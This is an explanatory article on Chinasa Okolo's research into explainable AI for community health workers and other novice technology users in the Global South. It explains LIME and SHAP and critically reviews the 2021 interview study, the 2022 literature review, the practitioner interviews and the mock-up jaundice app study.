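# Chinasa T. Okolo's research on explainable AI for the Global South

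## The research program and the explanation methods it examines

Chinasa T. Okolo is a computer scientist whose doctoral research at Cornell University dealt with explainable AI for people with little experience of digital technology. Explainable AI (XAI) covers methods meant to help people understand why an AI system gave a particular output or how the system works. Okolo studies it in the Global South (a working term for Africa, South and Southeast Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania), mainly among community health workers in rural India. Across these studies, she asks what an explanation must contain and what form it must take for someone who has never heard of AI but must act on its output.

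Okolo's CV dates the doctorate to 2018–2023, and Okolo's list of publications gives the dissertation's title as *AI Explainability in the Global South: Towards an Inclusive Praxis for Emerging Technology Users*. The main works are these:

- 2021: *It cannot do all of my work*, an interview study in which Okolo, Kamath and colleagues (2021) asked community health workers about AI-enabled phone apps. The co-authors were Srujana Kamath, Nicola Dell and Aditya Vashistha.
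- 2022: a systematic review of the research literature by Okolo, Dell and Vashistha (2022), *Making AI Explainable in the Global South*.
- 2023: the dissertation, and a short doctoral paper, *Navigating the Limits of AI Explainability*.
- 2024: a field study of explanations in a mock-up jaundice app, by Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*. Dhruv Agarwal was joint first author, with Dell and Vashistha.
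- 2024: interviews with people who build AI systems for social causes, by Okolo and Lin (2024), *Explainable AI in Practice*. The co-author was Hongjin Lin.

The subtitle of Okolo's 2023 doctoral paper, "Designing for Novice Technology Users in Low-Resource Settings", describes the research program. In this literature, a novice technology user is someone with little experience of digital devices and little or no knowledge of AI. Okolo lectured under the paper's title in February 2023, and the program guide for that year's AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, lists the paper among the student lightning talks.

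A talk on the dissertation, Okolo (2024), *AI Explainability in the Global South*, explains the reasoning more fully. Health workers will increasingly have to operate AI tools, but they know little about AI, form wrong ideas of how it works and at times trust its decisions above their own. Early deployments in poor settings have failed, slowing clinics down and inconveniencing patients. Explanations might prevent some of this, but nearly all research on them has looked at users in places like the United States and Europe. The talk's abstract describes the aim as finding out whether "(X)AI" is feasible in poor settings, with the brackets reflecting that the dissertation questions whether AI itself is useful, as well as whether explaining it is.

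After the doctorate, Okolo turned mainly to AI governance, first as a fellow at the Brookings Institution. According to Okolo's current biography, Okolo then founded the organisation Technecultura and became an AI policy specialist at the United Nations.

### Community health workers and the tools aimed at them

Many low-income countries rely on community health workers to bring basic care to places that the formal health service barely reaches. In the jaundice study, Okolo and colleagues describe these workers as usually women with a high-school education, whom health programs recruit locally and train for a few weeks. They go door to door, following approved protocols to provide family-planning advice, immunisations and care for mothers and newborns. Researchers credit them with raising breastfeeding and immunisation rates and reducing newborn deaths, but also find that they perform less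 well than they could, largely because they have so little medical knowledge.

Okolo and colleagues observe that instead of more training, which would address the problem directly, the workers are getting AI tools that diagnose diseases, read rapid tests, schedule visits and help manage patients. These tools appeal to health programs because they could supply skills that a few weeks of training cannot, such as recognising severe jaundice from a photograph. But a worker who lacks those skills is also poorly placed to notice when an app is wrong, so the quality of its explanation matters more for her than for a hospital doctor, who can fall back on years of training.

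The tools have changed since Okolo's fieldwork. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), a study of AI role-play training for health workers in rural India, reports that adoption is accelerating and that the tools now include chatbots for health information. It describes Okolo's first interviews as early work that predates large language models, the text-generating systems behind those chatbots.

### What counts as an explanation

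Okolo's definitions of explainable AI vary slightly. The 2022 review defines it as techniques that equip people who design, develop, integrate or use AI systems to "comprehend, trust, and manage them". The jaundice study defines it more narrowly, as methods that enable humans to understand a model's predictions. The narrower definition is probably safer, because a display may raise a person's confidence in an app without improving her understanding of it.

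A local explanation accounts for one prediction, a global explanation for the model's behaviour as a whole, and a cohort explanation for a group of predictions. The appropriate scope depends on the decision. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, distinguished trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. A health worker deciding whether to send a baby to hospital needs to judge the prediction, while an official deciding whether to buy the app needs to judge the model. Okolo's jaundice study uses only local explanations, on the ground that individual predictions matter most to end users. A worker who sees only these explanations cannot easily tell whether a feature that weighs heavily for one baby matters much across all babies.

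Explanation methods also differ in where the explanation comes from. An inherently interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow directly. An app that applied Kramer's rule, which clinicians use to judge jaundice in newborns by eye, would be an example. The rule is a five-row table that matches the yellow areas of the body to a range of bilirubin, the pigment that causes the yellowing. In the last row, yellow palms and soles mean a level of at least 306 micromoles per litre. Anyone who can read the table can check the app's result. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of such a model is the model itself.

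A neural network that classifies photographs uses too many numbers in its calculation for anyone to follow. Developers therefore add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure computes after the network has produced its result. Lundberg and Lee treat every such explanation as a second, simpler model that approximates the first. The approximation may be poor, and the user cannot compare it with the original model.

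Most post-hoc methods report feature importance, which is how much each part of the input (a pixel, a body region, a survey answer) pushed the model towards its output. Okolo and colleagues chose LIME and SHAP for the jaundice study because they are the two most popular of these methods.

### How LIME works

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is an explanation method by Ribeiro and colleagues. "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs no access to the inside of the model and works on any system that turns inputs, such as photographs, into outputs.

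1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, so that each patch is either present or absent.
2. Perturb the input: make many altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Query the model: run it on every copy and record the outputs.
4. Weight each copy by its nearness to the original photograph, so that lightly altered copies count for more.
5. Fit a simple model to these weighted results, normally a sum in which each patch has one coefficient, with a cap on the number of patches. The coefficients are the explanation.

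In symbols, the explanation for an input x is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of { L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) }

Here f is the original model, g is a candidate from a family G of simple models, and πₓ gives the nearness weights. L measures how badly g reproduces f near x. It is the sum, over all altered copies z, of the squared difference between the two models' outputs, weighted by πₓ(z). Ω(g) penalizes complexity and rises with the number of coefficients a reader has to take in. LIME looks for the g that matches f closely near x and has few coefficients.

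In the original paper, Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy on data not used in training. LIME revealed a flaw that the accuracy figure alone would not have shown. The classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those belonged to the atheism class.

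The check depended on a reader who knew that headers are irrelevant. Ribeiro and colleagues note that people usually have prior knowledge of the subject and can use it to accept or reject a prediction once they understand the reasons behind it. In their main example, a doctor sees that sneezing and headache counted towards a diagnosis of flu and that the absence of fatigue counted against it. They also expected laypeople to be comfortable with a small number of weighted features, and in their experiments non-experts using LIME could pick the better of two classifiers. These experiments don't show whether a health worker with a few weeks of training can do anything similar. Okolo and colleagues point out that user studies of explanation have relied mainly on crowdworkers in the United States.

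LIME also has technical limits. It can only explain a prediction in terms of the parts into which someone has divided the input. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", patch coefficients can't reveal that rule, because no single patch is responsible for the label. And if the model's output changes erratically even close to x, a simple sum may fit it badly.

### How SHAP works

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) starts from the game theory problem of dividing a sum fairly among the players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee treat features as the players. They divide the gap between the model's output for a given input and a base value, which is the average output expected when none of the features are known.

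A feature's contribution depends on what the model already has to go on, so the method considers every case. Take a set S of the other features, compute the model's expected output v(S) when only those are known, then add feature i and note the change. The Shapley value of i is a weighted average of all such changes:

φᵢ = Σ ( s! (M − s − 1)! / M! ) × ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, where s is the number of features in S and M is the total number of features. If one reveals the features one at a time in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that i causes over all possible orders.

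Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only explanation with three properties, among those that give each feature one number and add the numbers up. Local accuracy means that the values and the base value sum exactly to the model's output. Missingness means that a feature missing from the input gets zero. Consistency means that a feature's value does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more, or the same, whatever the other features are. LIME violates local accuracy or consistency when it uses the nearness weights that its designers chose by rule of thumb.

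Calculating the values exactly takes a lot of computation because the number of sets doubles with every added feature. Fifteen features already make 32,768 sets, so practical software estimates the values from a sample. It also commonly assumes that the features vary independently, an assumption that does not hold for jaundice.

### An invented example

Suppose a model estimates a baby's probability of severe jaundice from two signs, yellow feet and a yellow torso. In this made-up example, the estimate is 0.10 with neither sign, 0.50 with yellow feet only, 0.30 with a yellow torso only and 0.90 with both. If a baby has both signs, how much does each contribute to the estimate?

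| Order of adding the signs | Change from feet | Change from torso |
|---|---|---|
| Feet, then torso | 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 |
| Torso, then feet | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The two values sum to 0.80, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.90. LIME's result would depend on its weights. If the unaltered case has a weight of 1, each case with one sign removed has 0.5, and the case with neither sign has 0.2, the best-fitting sum starts at 0 and adds 0.54 for the feet and 0.34 for the torso. The total is 0.88, slightly below the model's output of 0.90.

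All of these numbers describe the model rather than the baby. Jaundice affects the whole body and yellow skin is only its sign, so a value of 0.50 for the feet does not mean that the feet have more jaundice than the torso. A second model that ignored the torso would give it a value of zero for the same child, even though the torso would be just as yellow. Jaundice also spreads down the body as it worsens, so a clinic would hardly ever see a baby with yellow feet and a clear torso, yet the calculation depends on giving the model that combination as an input.

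Developers want this information because it shows what the model relies on and where it might fail. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), a paper on diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa, notes that LIME, SHAP and similar methods were designed "primarily for technical and clinical audiences". But the output is a picture of a body with some regions coloured in. Most of the health workers in Okolo's jaundice study took the coloured regions to be the sick ones, which is a natural reading for people whose job is to look for signs of illness.

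## What developers build and whether they explain it

Health workers see an explanation only if an app's developers decide to include one. Okolo studied that decision by reviewing published research on explainable AI in the Global South and then interviewing people who build AI systems there. In the review, most developers computed explanations but very few tested them with the intended users, and the interviews partly explain why.

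### The 2022 review

Okolo and colleagues searched the ACM Digital Library, arXiv and Google Scholar between August and October 2021. They combined eight phrases for explainability, such as "explainable AI" and "model explainability", with 24 terms for a region or population, such as "Latin America", "farmers" and "low-literate". These 192 queries returned 208 papers. The team removed duplicates, literature reviews and papers that had the search terms only in their references, which left 115. They then dropped papers that were not about explainable AI or its use in the Global South, which left 16.

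All 16 papers appeared between 2019 and 2021, although the search had no start date. Six concerned India, five covered several countries, and one each concerned Brazil, Colombia, the Philippines, Kazakhstan and Africa as a whole. Health was the most common subject, with six papers. Thirteen papers applied a technical explanation method, usually one like SHAP or LIME, and all thirteen used at least some local data. The local share could be small. Only two of the eight datasets that Moninder Singh and colleagues used were local, one from Mexico and one from four East African countries.

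Only three of the 16 papers involved the people the system was meant for, and one of these was Okolo and her colleagues' own 2021 interview study with health workers. Only one team had put its system into use.

Okolo and colleagues compare the 16 papers they selected with the roughly 18,000 on explainable AI that Google Scholar listed for the same three years. This exaggerates the gap, because only the 16 had been screened. A fairer comparison would use the 208 papers their queries first returned, which are about 1 percent of the 18,000.

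Few of the papers involved users, but not every project has users in the ordinary sense. Kuhu Joshi and Chaitanya Joshi, for example, applied SHAP to a model that predicts whether an Indian woman has a job, and found that caste mattered less for younger generations. Their explanation is a finding for other researchers and policymakers. The lack of user testing is a more serious problem for tools that someone has to operate, such as the mosquito classifier that Mona Minakshi and colleagues designed for public health workers. They asked taxonomists to check its results, but taxonomists can already identify malaria mosquitoes without it.

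### A sales forecast and an HIV model

The only system in use was for fashion professionals. *Explainable AI based Interventions for Pre-season Decision Making in Fashion Retail* (Sajja, Manglik and colleagues, 2020) describes a forecasting tool that IBM Research India built for an Indian fashion house. It predicts a new garment's sell-through rate, the share of delivered stock that the shops sell, over the first four weeks. Designers and buyers usually make such forecasts by averaging the sales of similar garments, and the team expected them to distrust an unexplained prediction.

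The tool explains its forecasts in two ways. SHAP values show what moved a forecast away from the average. One dress had a forecast of 21.7 percent, below the average of 23.1 percent, mainly because of its colour, lack of sleeves and above-knee length. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would bring the forecast to a chosen target. For a target of 60 percent, the tool proposed stripes, a regular length and a button-down neckline, which raised the forecast to 58.7 percent. Sajja and colleagues report no sales of the altered dress, so a designer learns what changes the forecast but not whether shoppers would respond the same way.

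Two methods ranked the same model's features differently. To avoid confusing designers and buyers, the team set the tool to show them the SHAP ranking by default and kept the other for advanced users. This probably makes the tool easier to use, but it also hides a disagreement that might have made people more cautious.

Three designers and three buyers then rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed with the tool's explanations for 100 garments. They trusted the SHAP explanations more than the what-if answers. In discussion, however, the designers mainly praised having scattered databases and files in one place. The buyers liked seeing how similar-looking garments had sold, which is close to the old way of forecasting. The ratings show that the six professionals found the explanations acceptable, but not whether anyone understood the forecasts better or chose better garments. The designers also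 had to enter detailed attributes for each design, which added to their work.

*Learning Explainable Interventions to Mitigate HIV Transmission in Sex Workers* (Awasthi, Patel and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that was not yet in use. In 2017, social workers surveyed 11,016 female sex workers in five Indian states and recorded 222 variables. The researchers used the answers to build a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend on which others, with a probability attached to each link. Having at least one savings product was associated with a rise of up to 6 percent in the probability of using condoms with clients. Symptoms of depression were associated with a 14 percent fall in the probability that a woman would buy a condom on her own.

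Awasthi and colleagues warn that such data can't establish causes, although their abstract calls financial literacy training the "primary influence" on condom use. Field experts checked the network for bias, and a field trial was under way when the paper appeared. Awasthi and colleagues don't report trying to show the explanations to the women who supplied the data. The explanations are more useful to the organisations that decide what training to offer.

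Okolo and colleagues still count this paper among the three that engaged target users. Only one of the thirteen technical papers, the one on the fashion tool, would meet a stricter standard that required intended users to see the explanations and respond to them.

### How the search shaped the result

The review covers only papers in English, so it probably misses some work from Latin America, as Okolo and colleagues acknowledge. The search terms may add to the tilt towards India. They include India, Kenya and South Africa but not Brazil or Nigeria, so the search would find a study of a Brazilian hospital only if the paper also contained a term such as "Latin America" or "low-income".

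The search terms can't fully explain the imbalance, though. Two of the three countries they named are African, yet the search found only one paper focused on Africa, a philosophical essay by Mary Carman and Benjamin Rosman. India has many universities as well as research labs run by Microsoft, IBM and Google, and authors at Indian institutions wrote five of the six Indian papers. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) also acknowledges that much research on the Global South concentrates on India and its neighbours.

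The explainability search phrases leave out "interpretable", so the search may have missed some projects whose developers chose a model simple enough to need no separate explanation.

### Who takes part in tests of explanations

In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman (2024) collected studies from anywhere in the world that had tested AI explanations on people, and checked who those people were. Their search in July 2022 found 206 papers, 99 of which did not report the participants' country or region. Of the other 107, 87 had only participants from countries that psychologists call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), nine had only participants from elsewhere, and eleven had both. Fifty-three papers had participants from the United States and four had participants from India. One had participants from Africa but did not name a country.

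Researchers often generalised beyond these samples. Peters and Carman found conclusions about "users", "people" or "humans" at large in 75 of the 107 papers, and 63 of those 75 had only WEIRD participants. Their analysis supports Okolo's complaint with different databases and a much larger set of papers, although it too covers only work in English.

Peters and Carman think the omission matters because people from different cultures may want different kinds of explanation. In the psychological studies they cite, Americans tended to explain behaviour by a person's beliefs and character, while participants from India, Korea, Saudi Arabia and China more often mentioned norms and circumstances. In *Understanding AI outputs*, Carman and Peters (2024) illustrate the difference with a driver who stops at a red light. One explanation is that the driver believes the light is red and doesn't want to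 break the rules. Another is that the rules require drivers to stop. AI explanations usually refer to something inside the model, which Peters and Carman liken to citing the driver's beliefs.

Extending the argument from drivers to software is still a guess. None of the 206 papers compared how people respond to the two kinds of AI explanation, and Peters and Carman say that the data are lacking. The difference also looks small in their medical example. In one explanation, the program "thinks" that a patient has flu. In the other, it outputs flu because it was trained on diagnostic criteria. Both list the same symptoms. A health worker would need to know what a classifier is to understand either explanation, so her schooling and experience with software may well matter more.

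A person's country is a poor guide to their schooling. An Indian office worker who fills in online surveys counts as non-Western but may have little in common with a health worker who has never heard of AI. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) comes closer to measuring what Okolo cares about, because it sorted the participants of 121 user studies by how much they knew about AI, separating those with no knowledge from those with a little.

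### Evidence from later research

Recent studies still tend to recruit people who are comfortable with technology. *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026) chose digitally literate, highly educated participants because they were likely to adopt such systems early. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that short texts written by large language models generally improved how people perceived visual AI explanations, but many of its participants were also highly educated and used AI often. Both papers leave people with less education or digital experience to future research. Two examples don't establish how common this practice is, but they show that it has continued since the 2022 review.

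Reviews of related subjects differ widely in how much research they cover from poorer countries. Anuyah, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Considerations in AI Systems for the Global South*, had only twelve papers to synthesise. *Artificial intelligence in surgical care within low-income and middle-income countries*, which covers research up to July 2025, includes 475 studies. Of these, 64 percent came from China, about 10 percent from lower-middle-income countries (a group that includes India), and five studies from low-income countries. India therefore leads in Okolo's review partly because the search was not designed to cover China.

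Deployment was also rare in surgery, at 3 percent of the studies. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), however, raises the concern that systems already in use in the Global South often run without independent assessment. Both can be true, since a company can deploy a product without publishing a study of it.

Research on explainable AI for poor settings has also become more specialised. *Framework for developing explainable artificial intelligence models for neglected tropical disease diagnosis*, for instance, reviews work on a single group of diseases to propose a design framework. None of these publications repeats the 2022 count, so they can't show whether a larger share of projects now involves users.

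### What practitioners told Okolo and Lin

In May and June 2023, Okolo and Lin held video interviews with twelve people who build AI for social causes in the Global South. Ten worked in academia, some alongside a job in industry or a nonprofit. The other two worked for a government and a non-governmental organisation. Seven came from African countries and none from India, so the interviews include places that the review hardly covered. Their projects included detecting cassava disease in Uganda and deciding who should receive humanitarian aid. Eight had deployed their work to some extent.

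All twelve thought explainability would help them in their own work, for instance to find and fix errors in a model, but only three used it. One had used SHAP and other feature-importance measures, another LIME and SHAP, and the third decision trees and heatmaps. Some of the others first said they used such methods but could not name one, and Okolo and Lin counted them as non-users.

The figure of three out of twelve depends on what counts as explainability. Okolo and Lin counted decision trees as an explanation method, but not the linear program that another participant had chosen because its objective is visible. That participant also put technical explanations into plain words for partners, which is arguably what the partners needed most. Reclassifying one of the twelve participants would change the share by eight percentage points, so the figure can't be used to estimate how common explainability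 is among developers.

The study gives reasons for seven of the nine non-users, some of whom had more than one:

| Reason for not using explanation methods | Practitioners |
|---|---|
| Extra knowledge needed to use and interpret them | 3 |
| Too little computing power | 2 |
| Limited need for them in the project | 2 |
| Effort of building them into existing work | 1 |
| Constraints of the project | 1 |
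| Methods that do not scale | 1 |

A lack of computing power is an obstacle, since a team that already struggles to get graphics processors for its model has little capacity left for the repeated runs that LIME and SHAP generally need. Better tools would help with some of the other problems, such as the trouble one of the three users had getting explanation methods to work across platforms and programming packages.

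Better tools would not have helped every practitioner. One who studied gender bias in the translation of Ugandan languages had tried LIME and SHAP and found them inadequate because they could not show whether a system had correctly turned a gender-neutral sentence into a gendered one. These tools list the words that influenced an output, but judging the translation requires knowledge of the language.

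A researcher on humanitarian aid used explanation methods but optimised mainly for accuracy, and gave explanations low priority unless they were easy to add. Three of the twelve said they did not know exactly how their own algorithms reached results, which would make it hard for them to explain an output to anyone else. One of the three relied on the documentation to check that an algorithm worked as intended.

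### Doubts about end users

Some practitioners doubted that explanations would help the people using their systems. Okolo and Lin cite two who worked with policymakers and bankers, so the doubts were not only about people with little schooling. One of the two said that even people with engineering backgrounds find the models hard to understand. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) raises similar doubts about how much explanations help people with little education or digital experience, and suggests that many of them may come to trust a system through experts or by using it themselves.

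Other participants thought that users need explanations because they may otherwise misuse a system or be unable to challenge it. The two positions are compatible, since a banker may need some account of why a model rejected a loan and still learn nothing from a SHAP chart. Several practitioners thought that users should above all know what data had gone into a system, and that its inner workings mattered less.

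Okolo and Lin distinguish direct end users, who operate a system, from indirect ones, who are affected by its decisions. In an aid program, officials are the direct users, and families whose payments depend on the system are the indirect ones. *You can't build what you don't understand* (Okolo and Lin, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that practitioners rarely designed explanations with indirect users in mind.

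The aid researcher wanted policymakers to have a general sense of the algorithm and to "feel comfortable with it", but didn't expect them to understand individual decisions. An official who knows only how the system works in general can't tell a family why it was turned down. The researcher was interested in finding nontechnical ways to explain the system to such families.

Okolo and Lin conclude that many of the practitioners who used explainability did so mainly to get papers published, and that academic incentives work against users. The evidence for "many" is thin, since only three participants used explanation methods and they attribute this motive to just one, the aid researcher. It is still plausible that academic incentives have this effect, because adding a SHAP chart to a paper takes little time, while testing it with farmers or health workers takes money and fieldwork, and several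 participants complained of short publication timelines.

Okolo and Lin recruited through social media, mailing lists and direct emails, and required participants to speak English. They acknowledge that their small sample may not represent the Global South. The sample's tilt toward academics matters most for the point about publication, because people whose careers depend on papers will naturally think of explanations as something to put in them. Companies that sell apps to health programs have other incentives, and the only three participants from industry also worked in academia.

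## How community health workers understood AI and its explanations

Okolo's fieldwork began by studying what health workers thought about AI itself, before showing them any explanations. For *It cannot do all of my work*, Okolo, Kamath and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 community health workers in Uttar Pradesh, a state with some of India's poorest health outcomes. Because of the pandemic, they held the interviews by telephone, from June to August 2020. Each worker first watched a short video in which a health worker examines a sick baby, suspects pneumonia and scans the child with an app, which confirms the diagnosis. The baby's mother is enthusiastic about the app in one version of the video and distrusts it in the other.

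None of the 21 community health workers could say what artificial intelligence was, though nine guessed that the app used the camera to look for symptoms. Seventeen said they would trust the app. Six would trust the app over their own judgment if the two differed. Nineteen thought patients would trust the health worker more than the app.

Okolo and colleagues find this trust worrying because the video mentions that the app sometimes makes mistakes. But in both versions of the script in their appendix, the health worker tells the mother that tests have shown the app to be highly effective and that it makes few errors. The app's diagnosis also matches what she already suspects. The seventeen may simply have believed a fellow health worker in the video, which would not make them especially credulous.

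Their confidence about catching errors is harder to defend. Fifteen believed they could tell from experience when the app was wrong, and only one considered that she might miss a mistake. If they thought it was wrong, they would repeat the test until the result matched their opinion, so the app could not protect them from their own errors.

### The mock-up jaundice app

For the jaundice study, Okolo and colleagues met 35 workers in person at health centres in western Uttar Pradesh. All were women, with an average of 14 years in the job. Twenty-eight had at most a high-school education, none used a computer, and most had never heard of AI. The app was a design probe, a mock-up meant to draw out reactions, and no model ran behind its screens. A session went like this:

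1. The interviewer asks the worker how she recognises jaundice, then demonstrates the app on a tablet.
2. The worker photographs a life-size baby doll that the team has coloured yellow.
3. The app displays a result, moderate or severe jaundice, which the team chose before the interview.
4. The worker says how she thinks the app arrived at it.
5. She looks at a picture in the style of LIME or SHAP, thinks aloud about what it means and answers questions.
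6. She does the same with the other picture, then says which she prefers and whether such explanations would help her in a real app.

The team recorded 15 hours of audio, or about 26 minutes per worker. That is little time to get used to a new app and two unfamiliar kinds of diagram.

### Kramer's rule and the pictures

The pictures depended on Kramer's rule, which dates from 1969. Its five rows follow the yellow colour down the body, from the head and neck to the upper trunk, the lower trunk and thighs, the arms and lower legs, and finally the palms and soles. In *Reliability of visual assessment of neonatal jaundice among neonates of black descent*, a Tanzanian study, doctors applied the rule by undressing each newborn and pressing the skin with a thumb to see the colour underneath.

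The rule is also imprecise. Its bilirubin ranges overlap so much that a level of 200 micromoles per litre fits three of the five rows. *Kramer Score, an Evidence of Its Use in Accordance with Indonesian Hyperbilirubinemia* (Sampurna, Mapindra and colleagues, 2021) compared the score with blood tests from 280 infants in Indonesian hospitals. Of the infants whose yellowing reached only the upper trunk, 24 percent needed phototherapy, a light treatment that helps the body remove bilirubin. Of those with yellow arms and lower legs, 29 percent did not need it. Sampurna and colleagues call the score invalid for deciding whom to treat, although the World Health Organization still advises it for remote areas where no one can measure bilirubin. *Demystifying non-invasive approaches for screening jaundice in low resource settings* adds that the yellowing does not always spread in the same order, and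 cites evidence that the rule misses many cases among Black newborns. An app could therefore be wrong about a baby even when its explanation agrees with Kramer's rule and the worker understands it.

Okolo and colleagues simplified the rule for their pictures by highlighting only the areas they associated with each result: the hands and feet for severe jaundice, and the shoulders, arms, torso and legs for moderate jaundice. A severely jaundiced baby is yellow all over, but the picture for severe jaundice had the smaller highlighted area. Some workers noticed that the image labelled "moderate" had more yellow squares than the one labelled "severe", and suspected that either the labels or their own understanding was wrong.

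The LIME-style screen had two images, the original photograph and a copy with coloured regions. The SHAP-style screen had four images, the original and one copy for each severity level, in order of the app's supposed confidence. Coloured squares covered the copies, and below them was a number line the team had taken from a standard SHAP example. A real model might have produced quite different images.

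Before the interviews, staff of the local partner organisation objected to the red that LIME and SHAP normally use, because public health messages use red for danger. The team switched to yellow and grey for LIME and to yellow and green for SHAP. This avoided the association with danger. But yellow now meant "contributed to the result" on a picture of a disease that turns the skin yellow, so the change probably strengthened another wrong association, between the highlighting and the yellow skin.

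The paper's caption for the LIME screen also gives the result first as "mild" and then as "moderate". This may be only an error in the caption, but if the screen had the same mismatch, the team caused some of the confusion.

### What the workers saw

Most of the workers mistook the highlighted regions for symptoms. When an interviewer asked one worker why the baby's foot wasn't yellow, she said that the foot had less jaundice than the rest of the body. The picture was supposed to show that the clear foot had counted towards a moderate result and against a severe one. All the workers knew that jaundice affects the whole body, but they overlooked this whenever they discussed the pictures.

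This mistake does little harm if a model relies on the same signs as a clinician, but it matters when the model relies on something irrelevant, such as the colour of a blanket. A developer who saw the blanket highlighted would suspect the model, but a worker who expects highlights to be medical findings might look for a medical reason, and the interviews suggest that she would find one. For example, one worker thought the app had detected jaundice because the doll looked cranky.

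The workers already associated green with safety, yellow with a warning, red with danger, and grey or blue with a lack of blood. One attributed a grey face to the baby's darker skin. Another concluded from the darker outlines of the yellow patches that the jaundice was worse at the edges and trying to spread.

Workers had more trouble with several images of the same baby. Some thought the images showed different babies, while others thought they showed one baby getting sicker. To fit the order of the images, one worker made up a full history in which the baby fell ill, improved with medicine and then relapsed into severe jaundice.

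Workers also misunderstood the numbers. One took "95%" for a body temperature, which made some sense because Indians usually measure it in Fahrenheit, but that reading didn't fit the 3 and the 2 beside the other images. Many read −0.000010 on the number line as 10. Only one of the 35 workers could use the colour bar, the strip showing which shades meant more or less importance. Another saw that three-quarters of the bar was yellow and concluded that the child had jaundice in three parts out of four.

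More than half of the workers had finished high school, so schooling can't be the whole reason. They also compared the app to thermometers and blood pressure monitors, which give a single reading with no explanation or measure of its reliability, so a confidence score had no obvious counterpart. Several workers said a machine could not be wrong. When an explanation contradicted their intuition, they doubted their own knowledge of jaundice.

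The team translated "predicted" awkwardly, using a Hindi word that also means "prophecy". One worker understood from it that the app's result was uncertain and that a doctor would give the actual diagnosis. This was one of the better interpretations, since it is a sensible way to treat such an app.

### Changing the pictures

Okolo and colleagues revised the pictures throughout the fieldwork in response to what workers told them.

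| Change | How workers responded |
|---|---|
| A label on the original photograph, "The image you entered" | Most still did not see that it was only for reference |
| Dark and light pink instead of yellow and grey | They no longer saw danger, but took dark pink for more severe jaundice |
| Confidence in words instead of percentages | They understood it no better |
| Larger images for more confident results | Many saw children of different ages |
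| SHAP: circles and squares without colour | They relied less on the idea of sick and healthy parts, and began to understand with help |
| LIME: one image with outlined regions and a written explanation | Some came close to the intended meaning once they had read the text |

The pictures without colour worked best. One worker explained that the circled parts played a larger role in detecting the baby's jaundice and that the other parts informed the computer less, which is close to the standard account of feature importance. Another thought the stomach mattered most because it had the biggest circle. Workers also tended to skip the text until an interviewer asked them to read it, so they might skip it on a home visit, where there would be no interviewer.

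The paper contradicts itself on how much removing colour helped. According to the findings, only a few workers benefited and most continued to see symptoms, but according to the discussion, understanding "drastically improved". The findings are more believable because they come with examples, though the examples are mixed. Okolo and colleagues name three workers who came closer to understanding the LIME picture, and one of them is the woman who said there was less jaundice in the foot.

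It is also hard to credit the improvement to the removal of colour, because the final LIME picture had no second image and had a new written explanation. Different workers saw different versions, and the paper doesn't report how many saw each. Workers who did better may have had more patient interviewers or known more about jaundice.

### Why workers still wanted explanations

Despite their confusion, the workers strongly supported putting explanations into the app. Many hoped the app would teach them to recognise jaundice and judge its severity. One said the explanations should stay only if workers could understand them.

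The health workers also wanted something to show families. Two said patients trusted them more when they used visual aids, such as the paper charts they carry to teach pregnant women when to seek urgent care. Others expected that parents who saw an explanation would take the diagnosis more seriously and go to a doctor sooner. One worried that too much detail would make villagers panic.

Learning from an explanation and using it to persuade parents are both good reasons to want one, but neither involves checking the app. Workers who misunderstand an explanation will learn mistakes from it, for instance that jaundice can be in the hands and not in the face. A picture that persuades parents will do so even if the diagnosis is wrong. Okolo and colleagues found that most workers already trusted the result highly and that the explanations increased their trust.

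In *We Are Tired of Explaining*, researchers showed 20 health workers in Rajasthan a chatbot for practising difficult conversations about family planning. Several proposed using it outside training, by playing its voice to persuade family members or asking it for clinical information. The researchers regard this as a risk, since a family that gives in to a persuasive voice has not necessarily made an informed choice.

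Politeness may have inflated the support for explanations in the jaundice study. In 2020 the team worried that workers would praise an app just to please the researchers, so they made the video with the distrustful mother. In the jaundice interviews, the researchers took no similar precaution. They demonstrated an app they had brought and then asked whether its explanations would be useful.

### Would workers act on a wrong result?

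Okolo and colleagues warn repeatedly about overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong or unchecked. Their study gives reasons to worry about overreliance but doesn't measure it. They never deliberately gave a worker a wrong result, and a painted doll has no bilirubin level to check a result against. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether the explanations failed because of the drawings, the complexity of jaundice or LIME and SHAP themselves. They also didn't show the same screens to doctors or office workers, so it is unclear how much of the confusion was particular to community health workers.

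People other than health workers also defer to AI. For *Because AI is 100% right and safe*, Kapania, Siy and colleagues (2022) interviewed 32 people in India and surveyed 459. Of those surveyed, 79.2 percent indicated that they accepted AI decisions. The researchers call this pattern "AI authority", meaning that people let AI influence what they do without adequate evidence of what it can do. Some respondents forgave AI's errors or blamed themselves, much like the health workers who doubted their own knowledge. Still, a general willingness to accept AI decisions is weak evidence of how someone would respond to a particular piece of bad advice.

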